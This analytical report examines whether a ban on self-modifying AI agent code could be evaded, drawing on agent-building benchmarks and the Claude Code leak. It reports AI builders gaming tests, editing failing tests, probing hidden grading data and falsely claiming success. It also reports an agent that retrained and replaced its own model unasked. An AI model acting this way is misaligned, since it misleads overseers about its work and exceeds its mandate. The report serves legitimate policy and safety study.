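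The new method accounts for only a small part of the drop in cost from $22,000 to $8. The DGM itself cost only $45 in the 2026 comparison, which used a cheaper model and far fewer task attempts. ELITE, the new method, then reduced that by a factor of between five and six. The reason for the lower price hardly matters to someone who has to rebuild a self-modifying agent and repeat its search.

### What the line counts cover

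Few of these projects publish line counts, and the figures in circulation measure different things. Where there is no count, a description of the parts gives a rough idea of the size:

| System | What the agent edits | Size | What that covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent | Its own tools, during a task | About 100 lines, plus prompts | mini-SWE-agent's core loop |
| DGM | Its own Python code | Two tools and a main agent file | The initial agent, without the outer loop or the tests |
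| SICA | Its own Python code | File and shell tools, three helper agents, an overseer | The initial agent |
| autoresearch | Training code for another model | About 630 lines | The small model and its training process, without the agent |

The 100 lines for Live-SWE-agent cover only mini-SWE-agent's loop, but one person could read even the whole package in a few days.

In the DGM's code repository, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, one file, coding_agent.py, holds most of the initial agent, and another, DGM_outer.py, starts the loop. Separate folders are for tools, prompts, running the two benchmarks, testing the system and plotting results. Someone who wanted only a working self-modifying agent could drop the plotting code, and with ELITE's method could also drop the benchmarks.

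So the first premise is sound for the simplest designs and likely for the DGM. It is less certain for SICA, whose starting agent does more. But even an exact count would leave out most of what a run depends on:

- The model does the reading, the proposing and the editing. The DGM's setup instructions ask for access keys to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.
- The benchmark supplies the tasks and the scoring. Users of the DGM have to download SWE-bench separately, in one particular version, and prepare the Polyglot exercises.
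- Isolated environments keep a bad edit from damaging the computer. The DGM relies on Docker, a widely used program for running software in sealed-off containers, and its repository warns that it executes untrusted code written by a model.
- The search takes computing power, which accounts for the two weeks and the $22,000. None of that expense shows up in the length of the program, before or after.

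A code restriction would leave all of these in place. SWE-bench and Docker are free to download, and ordinary software developers use both. This supports the argument that a restriction would be futile, except where the restricted code is an evolved scaffold, whose usefulness comes from the search that produced it.

Self-modification also makes it harder to define the restricted code. One run of the DGM turned a single codebase into about 40 different working versions, so a rule that listed only the original would be out of date after the first successful edit.

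### Two cases at the edge of the definition

ELITE also works on mini-SWE-agent, which was not designed to modify itself. When Ren, Rong and colleagues applied it with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the agent's score on the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3%.

An ordinary coding assistant can do a cruder version of this with no added code. A user of an open-source assistant such as OpenCode could download its source, ask the assistant to improve its own search tool, and start the edited version. By repeating these steps, the user would be running the DGM's loop by hand, only more slowly. The user isn't strictly necessary, because an assistant with shell access can launch programs, including a new copy of itself.

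In this case it is hard to say how large the self-modifying agent is. Self-modification required zero lines of added code, but the code that does the work is the entire assistant, which can be hundreds of thousands of lines in a commercial product. Neither number would help a legislator identify dangerous programs. A definition based on a program's purpose would not help much either, since a developer can leave the purpose unstated.

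The other case is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. People often mention it, and its length of about 630 lines, in discussions of self-improving AI. Fortune (2026) explains that those lines contain a small language model and the process that trains it. An AI agent changes this code, runs a short training experiment, and keeps the change if the small model gets better. The agent is improving a separate, much weaker model and doesn't change its own scaffold or weights.

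The 630 lines don't include the agent either, so the figure measures the code being experimented on rather than a whole self-improving agent. When Red Hat (2026) tried autoresearch on its cloud platform, the agent was Claude Code, which ran 198 experiments without human intervention in a single session of more than 20 hours. It found, among other things, that smaller batches of training data improved the model by allowing more training steps in the fixed time.

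Autoresearch may still matter more to lawmakers than the DGM. Casar's stated target is AI that builds better AI, and Karpathy expects every leading lab to use the same approach on its large models, though he acknowledges that it is much more complex at that scale. A restriction on self-modifying scaffolds would not cover autoresearch, and restricting autoresearch's 630 lines of code would mean restricting a short training program of a kind that many students write.

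An agent can even change its own model without special code. In Irregular's 2026 study *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had asked it to.

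## Whether coding models can build an agent from a description

The second premise of the futility argument is that available models can build a working agent from a description of it, such as the research paper that introduced it. Someone who can't get the agent's code may still have such a description. Three benchmarks from 2026 test how well coding agents build other agents, and a fourth tests how well they rebuild ordinary programs. Coding agents mostly score poorly, but most of the tasks are harder than rebuilding a simple self-modifying agent.

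### Agents built to order

The most thorough test is *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which dates from October. It sets 25 tasks, each written as a customer's commission, and calls the coding agent that does the work the "builder". The builder starts from an empty folder in ten creation tasks, adds features to an existing agent in ten editing tasks, and tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score in five optimisation tasks.

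One creation task is to build an agent that translates scientific papers. The builder receives four documents covering the goal, the command that starts the agent, its required output files, nine functional requirements and the available resources. The finished agent has to preserve formulas and page layout, read scanned pages, and produce an offline viewer that links each paragraph to its translation.

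For each creation and editing task, the builder sees two example cases. On creation tasks, it can submit up to ten versions within eight hours, and it gets a score and feedback on the examples after each one. The researchers then freeze the agent and run it on six held-out cases, which also cover requirements that are in the documents but not in the examples. An agent that doesn't start, runs out of time or produces no readable output scores zero on that case. Otherwise, another model grades the result from 0 to 100 against a list of requirements.

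Within each group of tasks, all the finished agents run on the same model. In the notation A = (S, M), the builder writes the scaffold S while the model M stays fixed, so differences in score reflect the scaffold.

Wang and colleagues compared five builders, all of them running in Codex. The optimisation column gives the percentage of the gap between the original agent's score and a perfect score that the builder closed:

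| Builder | Weights | Creation | Editing | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 13.7 | 23.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 5.8 | 31.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 19.1 | 31.6 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 15.1 | 14.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Most creation builds did worse than the best averages suggest. Of the 50 builds, 20 scored zero, and the median was 3.4. Only three scored above 50. Theorem-proving agents built by GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66.7 and 63.0, and an agent built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to repair bugs in software projects scored 60.0.

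The bug-repair task is the most relevant to self-modifying agents because the DGM and SICA both start from an agent that edits code. Wang and colleagues based the task on SWE-agent, the predecessor of mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 60.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.7, and the other three builders scored zero.

The optimisation tasks resemble one round of the DGM, in which an agent edits an agent to make it score higher. Of the 25 edited agents, 13 beat the original on held-out tasks, nine did worse and three did equally well. Unlike a single round of unsupervised editing, a search like the DGM's can tolerate that success rate, because it tests every edit and can go back to an earlier version.

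### Finished-looking agents that don't work

Eleven of the 50 creation builds ended development with a score of 90 or more on their two examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. At least ten of them scored 50 or less on the held-out cases. Only three of the 50 builds scored above 50 there, each with at least 60, and any two of those scores would have raised the average of the eleven above 9.9.

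In one extreme case, Qwen3.6 wrote a database agent as a single 2,073-line script that never calls a language model. The script looks for phrases from the two example requests and runs prewritten queries for them. Its development score peaked at 99. It failed all six times on the held-out cases, which involve other databases and questions. Five of those failures came after a hundredth of a second.

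Reading the code would not have exposed most of the failures. Wang and colleagues had a model grade the source code of every agent built from a description, without running it. Excluding those built by Qwen3.6, whose code got the lowest marks, the agents that scored zero when run averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8. Of 270 logged runs, 157 (58%) produced no valid result, nearly always because the agent stopped with an error or ran out of time.

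The builders' reports were more reliable, but not reliable enough to replace a test. On creation and optimisation tasks, builders claimed success in 40 final reports, and nine of those claims conflicted with the builder's own records. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final bug-repair program produced the required output for both examples, although it had never run that version of the file. Builders said the work was incomplete in 21 reports, none of which conflicted with the records.

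Crashes are easy to notice. Some happened because an agent tried to install software in a folder that the rules had made read-only, which a user could fix in minutes. Agents that run without errors but do too little are a bigger problem. One agent for writing software documentation passed every basic check and reported that it had finished, but left four of its five required types of output empty in every held-out case.

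A rebuilt self-modifying agent could fail in the same way. If the builder left out the automatic checks ELITE depends on, or got them wrong, the program would look complete and run but make no progress.

### Incomplete descriptions

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) makes builders put the specification together themselves, whereas AgentSWE gave its builders a full written one. Each of the 53 tasks is to build a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company or a bank. The company's rules are scattered across handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings, and in some tasks a simulated client knows requirements that the records omit. The finished agent then serves simulated customers. It passes a conversation if it makes the right changes to the company's database and gives the customer the right information.

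Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, with a pass rate of 23.9%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with 22.0%. Agents that an expert built with a model's help had a pass rate of 82.2%. The expert had helped create the benchmark and knew the correct rules from the start, so that figure isn't a fair measure of what a human developer would achieve.

The low average comes largely from the bank, which accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks. Agents built by Opus 5 passed 5.9% of conversations for the bank, compared with 72.8% for the shop, 55.9% for the airline and 48.2% for the telecoms company. The bank has 2,969 rules, while the other companies have between 85 and 155 each. On tasks that covered the whole bank, builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest.

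So a lot of the failure came before any programming, when the builders had to work out what the agent should do. Someone rebuilding the DGM would find this step much easier, because the published description is a single paper and a model can read all of it.

A description can still lack the one detail that matters. When Shi and colleagues tested adding a single line of advice on the telecoms tasks, to sort requests by purpose and review each tool call before making it, the average score rose from 31% to 67%. Without this advice, nearly all the builders had settled on a plain loop around one model.

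More detail doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues gave builders a long recommended design for an agent that turns documents into slides, and the average score over three builds fell from 29.6 to 7.4. The same kind of advice made almost no difference to the translation agent. With so few builds, the drop could partly be chance. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a paper's level of detail alone determines whether a model will succeed.

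### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives coding models more than a description. They get a program's documentation and a working copy that they can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, with a median length of 8,635 lines. The models have no internet access. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compare the new version with the original.

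When the benchmark launched in May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs, at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt.

Stronger models have appeared since, but a score published under a model's name may not measure that model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers had trouble evaluating Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. On ProgramBench, this happened 100% of the time. Someone using a hosted model to rebuild restricted code might also have requests passed to a weaker model without noticing.

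ProgramBench is a stricter test than the second premise requires. A person who wants a self-modifying agent doesn't need it to print the same error messages as the original or handle every rare option the same way. Most of the benchmark's programs are also far bigger than a basic agent, and models did consistently better on the simpler command-line tools than on programs like FFmpeg.

Current models do well at building web applications from scratch. On Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which tests this skill, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% in early December at about $22 per test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon scored just over 80%. These models are newer than AgentSWE's builders, which may explain part of the difference in results. Agents may also be harder to get right than web applications, because the model inside an agent can respond differently to the same input each time.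 Separating the two explanations would require running the newest models on AgentSWE.

### Building a coding agent with a good test

AgentSWE's tasks are broader than building a self-editing loop. Wang and colleagues started from existing open-source agents and added capabilities to make the tasks harder. The DGM's loop and first agent are much simpler, and ELITE can start from mini-SWE-agent, which a code restriction would have little reason to cover.

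*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the relevant task. In two parts of the benchmark, the builder writes a general coding agent for either SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. The builder has 24 hours and can send its agent to a scoring service at any time to learn which development tasks the agent solves. The researchers then score the agent on held-out tasks.

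All the finished agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their model. Lu and colleagues ran two scaffolds written by people, Terminus-2 and OpenHands, with the same model for comparison. The scores are averages over three builds, or over three runs for the human-written scaffolds:

| Who wrote the scaffold | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People (Terminus-2) | 63.7% | 32.6% |
| People (OpenHands) | 54.4% | 28.5% |
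| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.3% | 26.2% |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 47.6% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5% | 18.3% |

Across the benchmark's five subjects, which include mathematics and science, only 5 of 39 combinations of coding model and subject beat the human baseline. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote scaffolds that beat the two human ones. Opus 4.7 also nearly matched the better human scaffold on SWE-bench.

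The best coding agents were small loops with a few tools, much like mini-SWE-agent. They added refinements such as searching the code for names in the bug report before calling the model, and giving the agent one reminder to check its work before finishing. This is good evidence that a strong model can write the kind of agent that a self-modifying system starts from.

Lu and colleagues found that how often a builder used the scoring service was only weakly related to the final score. The better builders tended to work longer and to leave more time between tests. A reliable test may be useful mainly because it shows which attempt to keep.

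### Where a reliable test could come from

A person rebuilding a coding agent can set up something similar, because SWE-bench's tasks and tests are free to download. They could show the builder some of the tasks and keep the rest for a final check. Most of AgentSWE's commissions, such as the slide-making agent, have no comparable public test.

A small test can overstate how much an agent has improved. In AgentSWE's optimisation tasks, builders had 10 to 50 development cases, and the version with the best development score became the final one. On average, these versions gained 13.1 points in development but only 1.8 on held-out cases. On PinchBench, a benchmark of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote separate instructions for each kind of development task. Its agent gained 59.4 points in development and lost 15.1 on the held-out tasks.

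SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is enough to reduce this problem, but the best models now solve nearly all of them. In Vals AI's ranking, which is now archived, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%, both in mini-SWE-agent. A badly broken scaffold would still stand out by scoring far lower. But with only three points left to gain, the benchmark could hardly show whether an agent's edits to itself were improving it.

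Using a weaker model for the test would leave more room, though it would not solve the problem of memorised answers.

The builder also must not be able to tamper with the test. Shi and colleagues found that builders tried to get at hidden test data or the grading system in 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the scaffold. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the builder's environment. But builders also wrote their own tests, and in six runs the builder changed a test its agent had failed instead of changing the agent. Someone who lets a coding assistant write both the agent and its only test could easily end up with a program that passes the test but doesn't work.

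### The price of repeated attempts

Builds by the same model can turn out very differently, so it may pay to try several times. Wang and colleagues had three builders attempt eight tasks three times each. These repeated builds give a rough value for p, the chance of success in the formula R = (c + v) / p, once there is a definition of success. The table shows how much the definition matters:

| Builder and task | Held-out scores | 30 or more | 50 or more | 90 or more |
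|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, adding a feature to a tutoring agent | 32.8, 33.3, 90.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, creating a bug-repair agent | 0.0, 33.3, 56.8 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, creating a database agent | about 5, 6.5, 11.0 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Suppose we count a build as successful if it scores at least 50 on held-out cases. This threshold is lenient because an agent can reach it while falling well short of its requirements. For the bug-repair agent, the probability of success, p, is 1/3, so the expected cost of getting one successful build is three times the cost of building and testing one agent.

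Wang and colleagues give no costs in dollars, but GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex cost an average of $18 per build in τ^τ-Bench, which can stand in for c. For v, which has to cover many rounds of self-editing, the $45 that a complete DGM search cost in the 2026 comparison will do. The expected cost is then

R = ($18 + $45) / (1/3) = $189

If a run still cost $22,000, as the original DGM run did, R would be about $66,000, almost all of it for testing. Regeneration has therefore become much cheaper because these systems cost less to run, even if models are no better at writing the code.

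The $189 estimate is rough, because one success in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 91% (a 95% confidence interval), which puts R between about $70 and $7,500. In the main comparison, three of the 50 creation builds scored above 50. Using that 6% as p gives an R of about $1,050, but the 6% mixes strong and weak builders and ten very different tasks. Each AgentSWE build also included up to ten rounds of feedback, so an attempt here is more than a single request to a model.

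All of these sums depend on a reliable test. Suppose a person instead stopped at the first build that scored 90 or more on the two example cases. In AgentSWE, 11 of 50 creation builds reached that score, so the person would need four or five attempts on average and spend about $80 on building. At most one of those 11 builds scored above 50 on held-out cases, so the chance that the chosen agent worked would be 9% or less.

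The database agent would be an even worse purchase. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three builds scored 99 on the examples, but none scored above 11 on the held-out cases. More attempts by the same model at a task like that may only produce more agents that look finished but fail on new cases.

### Open-weight builders and untested models

Access to a coding model is hardest to deny when its weights are open. In AgentSWE, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat both OpenAI models on creation tasks and matched the better one on editing tasks. A DeepSeek model graded the editing tasks and may have favoured its own family, but GPT-5.6 Sol graded the creation tasks, so any similar bias there would have favoured the OpenAI models.

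The strongest Claude models did better than open-weight models on the other two agent-building benchmarks. Opus 4.7's scaffolds solved nearly twice as many SWE-bench tasks as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. On τ^τ-Bench, Opus 5 scored 23.9% and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 17.9%. A determined person who lost access to hosted models would therefore build a somewhat worse agent, but could still build one.

Qwen3.6, a smaller open-weight model with 35 billion weights, can run on a well-equipped personal computer. It scored zero on all ten editing tasks because it never submitted anything, and it averaged 2.3 on creation. Someone who wants to rebuild an agent without using any company's servers may need much better hardware than a well-equipped personal computer.

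All of these scores probably understate what coding models can do now. AgentSWE tested no Claude or Gemini model as a builder, and none of the three studies of agent-building covered recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Neon. One new version can make a large difference. Scaffolds written by Opus 4.6 averaged 44.3% on SWE-bench, while those written by Opus 4.7 averaged 60.9%.

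None of these researchers asked a model to rebuild a self-modifying agent, and no one seems to have published such a test. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give a builder the DGM paper without its code, run the rebuilt system for 80 rounds, and compare its best agent with the original's on held-out tasks. Repeating this ten or twenty times would give a usable value for p. The DGM's code is public, so a model might succeed partly by remembering it from training. That would be a flaw in a benchmark, but the same memory would help a person trying to get round a restriction.

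## Rewriting code that has already leaked

The builders in those benchmarks started from a description or a set of requirements. Someone who has the original code has an easier job, and many people would still have it under a code restriction. The DGM's code is already public, and a ban would be unlikely to reach every copy. The best-known case of people rewriting an agent's code while its owner tried to remove it is Claude Code. Its source leaked in March 2026, and an AI-assisted rewrite appeared within hours.

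### The leak and the takedowns

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Users normally get a scrambled version that they can run but can't easily read. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the March 30 version also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the original. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file, and the source code had spread across GitHub by March 31.

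The source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Other reports give a more exact figure of 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), so in the notation A = (S, M), Anthropic lost control of S but not of M.

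Late on March 31, Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners have copied material taken off websites. The notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, which are users' personal copies, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. A year earlier, after a smaller leak of Claude Code, GitHub had disabled 438 repositories for the same reason (GitHub, 2025). Several reports of the 2026 takedown mistakenly give 8,100 as the number of notices rather than the number of repositories disabled.

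Many of the 8,100 repositories GitHub took down contained no leaked code. They were forks of the official repository where Anthropic invites bug reports and fixes. One developer's fork contained only an edit to a skill (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the others. The early figure of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" removed, from *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Schechner, 2026), therefore overstates how many copies of the leak GitHub took down.

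### What Jin rebuilt

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer and a heavy user of Claude Code, published the best-known rewrite, claw-code. In the project's early README, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), Jin describes waking at 4 a.m. on March 31 to news of the leak. Jin already had the code on a personal computer when the risk of legal action came up, then used OpenAI's Codex to port the core features to Python and published the result before sunrise. Jin was anticipating a takedown, since Anthropic did not send its notice until later that day.

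The repository gained 50,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in two hours, but stars are weak evidence of the rewrite's quality. According to the README, the leaked snapshot is "no longer part of the tracked repository state", so the repository apparently hosted the leak at first.

The early Python version, which Jin produced in a few hours, was closer to an annotated outline of Claude Code than to a substitute for it. One file described the original's commands, another described its tools, and the main program printed a summary of the port. The README lists commands for viewing these inventories and running tests, but none for giving the agent a task. Jin acknowledged that the port was not yet equivalent to the original when run.

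The project then moved to Rust, a faster programming language, and grew quickly. claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026), a progress report dated April 3, counts 48,599 lines of Rust by three authors. Another description gives about 20,000 lines, perhaps because it counts different files. By these counts, the Rust version was between 4% and 10% the size of the 512,000-line original.

A smaller program could still do most of the same work, since much of a commercial scaffold's code serves purposes other than completing tasks. But the progress report lists gaps in claw-code. Claude Code had 18 modules for its bash tool, including checks for destructive commands, while the main version of claw-code had one. Claw-code also didn't yet shorten very long outputs or condense long sessions the way Claude Code does.

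Claw-code's developers tested it with ten scripted scenarios. In each, a mock service sent prewritten replies in place of a real model's, and the test checked whether the program acted on them correctly, for instance by reading a file or refusing a forbidden edit. These scenarios test parts of the scaffold S without the model M, so they don't show whether the whole agent can fix a bug. *Lock down CLI-to-mock behavioral parity for Anthropic flows* (Yeachan-Heo, 2026), a developer's note from the same day, lists live responses from Anthropic's service as untested beyond the five scenarios that existed at that point.

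Nobody seems to have published a test of claw-code and Claude Code on the same tasks, so functional parity is unproven. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because claw-code works with an Anthropic API key, according to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the project's later README. A researcher could give both scaffolds the same Claude model and compare their scores on held-out coding tasks.

### Rewrites that people have tested

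Other rewrites come with better evidence. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests. Nineteen faults turned up afterwards but have since been fixed, and Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code. So AI can rewrite a program larger than Claude Code to a professional standard, at least when an expert directs the work and thorough tests already exist.

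Rewriting smaller programs takes less supervision. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite six open-source Python projects with access to the original code. A person pasted in fixed prompts but never edited the code. In the first part of the study, five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, each rewrote a face-swapping program of about 5,800 lines in three ways. The first draft took a median of 18 minutes, and all 15 rewrites passed a fixed set of behavioural tests after the agents had repaired them.

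In the second part, three models each redesigned all six projects from the ground up three times. At least 34 of the 54 rewrites passed the tests. One of the projects was agenticSeek, a browsing and coding agent of about 6,500 lines, which makes it a closer match for a self-modifying research agent than Claude Code is.

The tests were fairly lenient, with only five or six cases per project, and they ran between 20% and 58% of the original's lines. But they illustrate how much it helps to have the original, because the rewriter can run both programs on the same input and compare the outputs. That partly solves the problem of finding a reliable test, which many of the builders working from descriptions couldn't solve. It helps less with a self-modifying agent, because even two runs of the same agent can make different edits.

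AI agents do worse on stricter tests. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested 26 agent configurations once on each task, and many of the tasks involved translating a whole codebase into another language. None of the 26 attempts passed every test when translating Python to Go or JavaScript to Rust. The JavaScript-to-Rust translation is close to what claw-code's developers were attempting, since Claude Code is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. But a translation that fails a few tests may still be useful, and someone evading a ban can usually keep the original language.

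Claude Opus 5 passed all 4,184 checks when translating a text-processing program from C to Rust, but it scored zero because the graders found that it had copied the original's structure field by field instead of writing proper Rust. The copying would be a problem for someone who needed to show that the new code was independent, but not for someone who only wanted a working program.

### The "clean-room" label

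Jin's README calls claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which never sees the original code, writes a new program from that specification. The separation makes it much easier to show that the second team didn't copy. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the standard US case, the court found that a rewrite made this way did not infringe copyright.

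By this definition, claw-code's first version was not a clean-room rewrite. Jin studied the leaked source and describes a single session that ran "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree". He describes no separation between whoever read the original and whoever wrote the new code. In a later note, *Present Claw Code as the current Rust product*, the developer Yeachan-Heo treats the label as a matter of legal presentation and requires the documents to call the Rust version a clean-room implementation and "not a direct port or copy". However, the project's own progress report has "Rust Port" in its title.

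The law does not require a clean room for a rewrite to avoid infringing, but a clean room is a way to prove that the rewrite was independent. Independence is hard to prove when an AI model writes the code. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) notes that if the original program was in the model's training data, the model itself could be the source of copied material. Withholding the program's files from the model would therefore not be enough to prove independence.

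The similarity between two programs is also poor evidence of whether one was derived from the other. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released an AI-assisted rewrite under a more permissive licence and defended it with a similarity score of 1.29%. The library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that someone with "ample exposure" to the old code could not claim a clean room, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). In a study by Moumoula and colleagues, 42 of 54 ground-up rewrites had a similarity below 25%, even though all were made with the original at hand. Repeating the same prompt with the same model often moved the score across the 25% line.

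*Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could trace rewritten code to its source. An agent wrote specifications and tests for 282 real codebases, then rebuilt each program with the original hidden. The best detector that worked on the whole benchmark scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true source first 22% of the time, but the rewrite usually matched its source no more closely than independently written programs with similar purposes match each other. Hu and colleagues kept only rewrites that passed the tests, so the results show that working rewrites are hard to trace but don't measure how often an attempted rewrite succeeds.

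### Copyright takedowns and bans on function

Anyone who had the leaked files could already run them, but a rewrite was useful because it could stay on GitHub. Copyright covers how a program is written, not what it does, so new code with the same function may not infringe, whereas a plain copy does.

It is uncertain whether claw-code escaped Anthropic's copyright. Jenkins thinks it may well be a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), no court has ruled on whether a program is an "independent creation" if an AI system was given the original as input. The takedowns covered direct copies but not the AI rewrites, and claw-code was still on GitHub at the end of April. Anthropic might still have won in court, but it may have preferred not to find out, because Claude had written most of Claude Code and US copyright requires a human author.

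A ban on self-modifying agents would raise none of these questions, because the court would look at what the program does. The ban would apply whether the defendant had copied the code, translated it into Rust or built it in a clean room, and the difficulty of tracing a rewrite to its source would be no defence. US law already has a rule of this type, since the DMCA also prohibits tools designed mainly to break copy protection, regardless of who wrote them.

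*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* overlooks the difference between a licence and a law. Copyleft licences let anyone reuse a program on condition that derived versions carry the same terms. The paper argues that if such licences can't restrain people who rewrite ordinary software with AI, they certainly can't restrain an advanced AI that rewrites its own training code. This is a good argument against relying on licences, but it doesn't apply to a law against the rewriting itself.

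The Claude Code case is therefore strong evidence only against the narrowest kind of restriction, a list of forbidden codebases. A rewrite would escape such a list at least as easily as it escapes copyright, which also covers close adaptations. Officials enforcing a ban on what code does couldn't use GitHub's takedown process, because GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* limits it to material protected by copyright. GitHub also restores disputed material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court.

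The case is also weak evidence of whether people would break such a ban. Jin risked a civil claim over copying but no criminal penalty for what the program did, because publishing a coding agent is legal. Jin worked in public, asked for sponsors and, according to Jenkins, received credits from Elon Musk's company xAI that "greatly helped" with the rewrite. A developer facing prison for the same program might still write it, but would have to do without most of that help.

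## How much of an agent's capability lies in the model

The third premise of the futility argument is that most of an agent's capability lies in the model's weights, so people who lost access to restricted code would lose little even if they couldn't rebuild it. Researchers have tested claims like this by running the same model in several scaffolds, and their results seem to conflict. Current models perform about equally well across several good coding scaffolds, but in some studies switching scaffolds changed a model's score by more than 30 percentage points.

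### What "lies in" can mean

Taken literally, it makes little sense to ask what share of an agent's capability lies in the model, because the agent needs both a model and a scaffold. A model without a scaffold can't open a file, so it would resolve none of SWE-bench's tasks, and neither would a scaffold without a model. Economists call two inputs like these complements, because each is worth more with the other.

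It makes more sense to ask how much the score changes when one half of the pair changes and the other stays the same. With q(S, M) again standing for the quality of an agent's work, there are two comparisons:

- **Scaffold swap:** q(S₁, M) − q(S₂, M)
- **Model swap:** q(S, M₁) − q(S, M₂)

If swapping the model usually changes an agent's results more than swapping the scaffold does, then the agent's capability lies mostly in the model's weights. The answer depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Moving from a 2024 model to a 2026 one has a much larger effect than almost any change of scaffold, but switching between rival models nearly always matters much less than replacing a broken scaffold with a working one.

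People who lose access to a restricted scaffold can switch to S₀, the best legal one, so it doesn't matter how much worse they would do with a bad scaffold.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes close to showing that a strong model in mini-SWE-agent's 100-line loop is a better coding agent than a weak model in the best scaffold available. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent. The small open-weight model Qwen3.6 solved between 10 and 15 in each of three scaffolds. Its best result was also in mini-SWE-agent, so a bigger scaffold did not help it. A scaffold designed for Qwen3.6 might do better, but it would have to more than double the model's best score to match Opus 5.5.

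### Scaffold swaps compared with reruns

An agent rarely gets the same score twice, because the model's output varies from run to run. Earlier studies had mostly run each model once in each scaffold, so nobody could tell how much of a difference in scores came from the scaffold. Liu and Han reran unchanged agents on the same tasks and used the variation between runs as a baseline for judging the scaffold's effect.

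They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The 45 hard tasks are those that reviewers expected to take a programmer more than an hour. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen agents had fetched the human fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Each number in this table is the number of tasks solved in one run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
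|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
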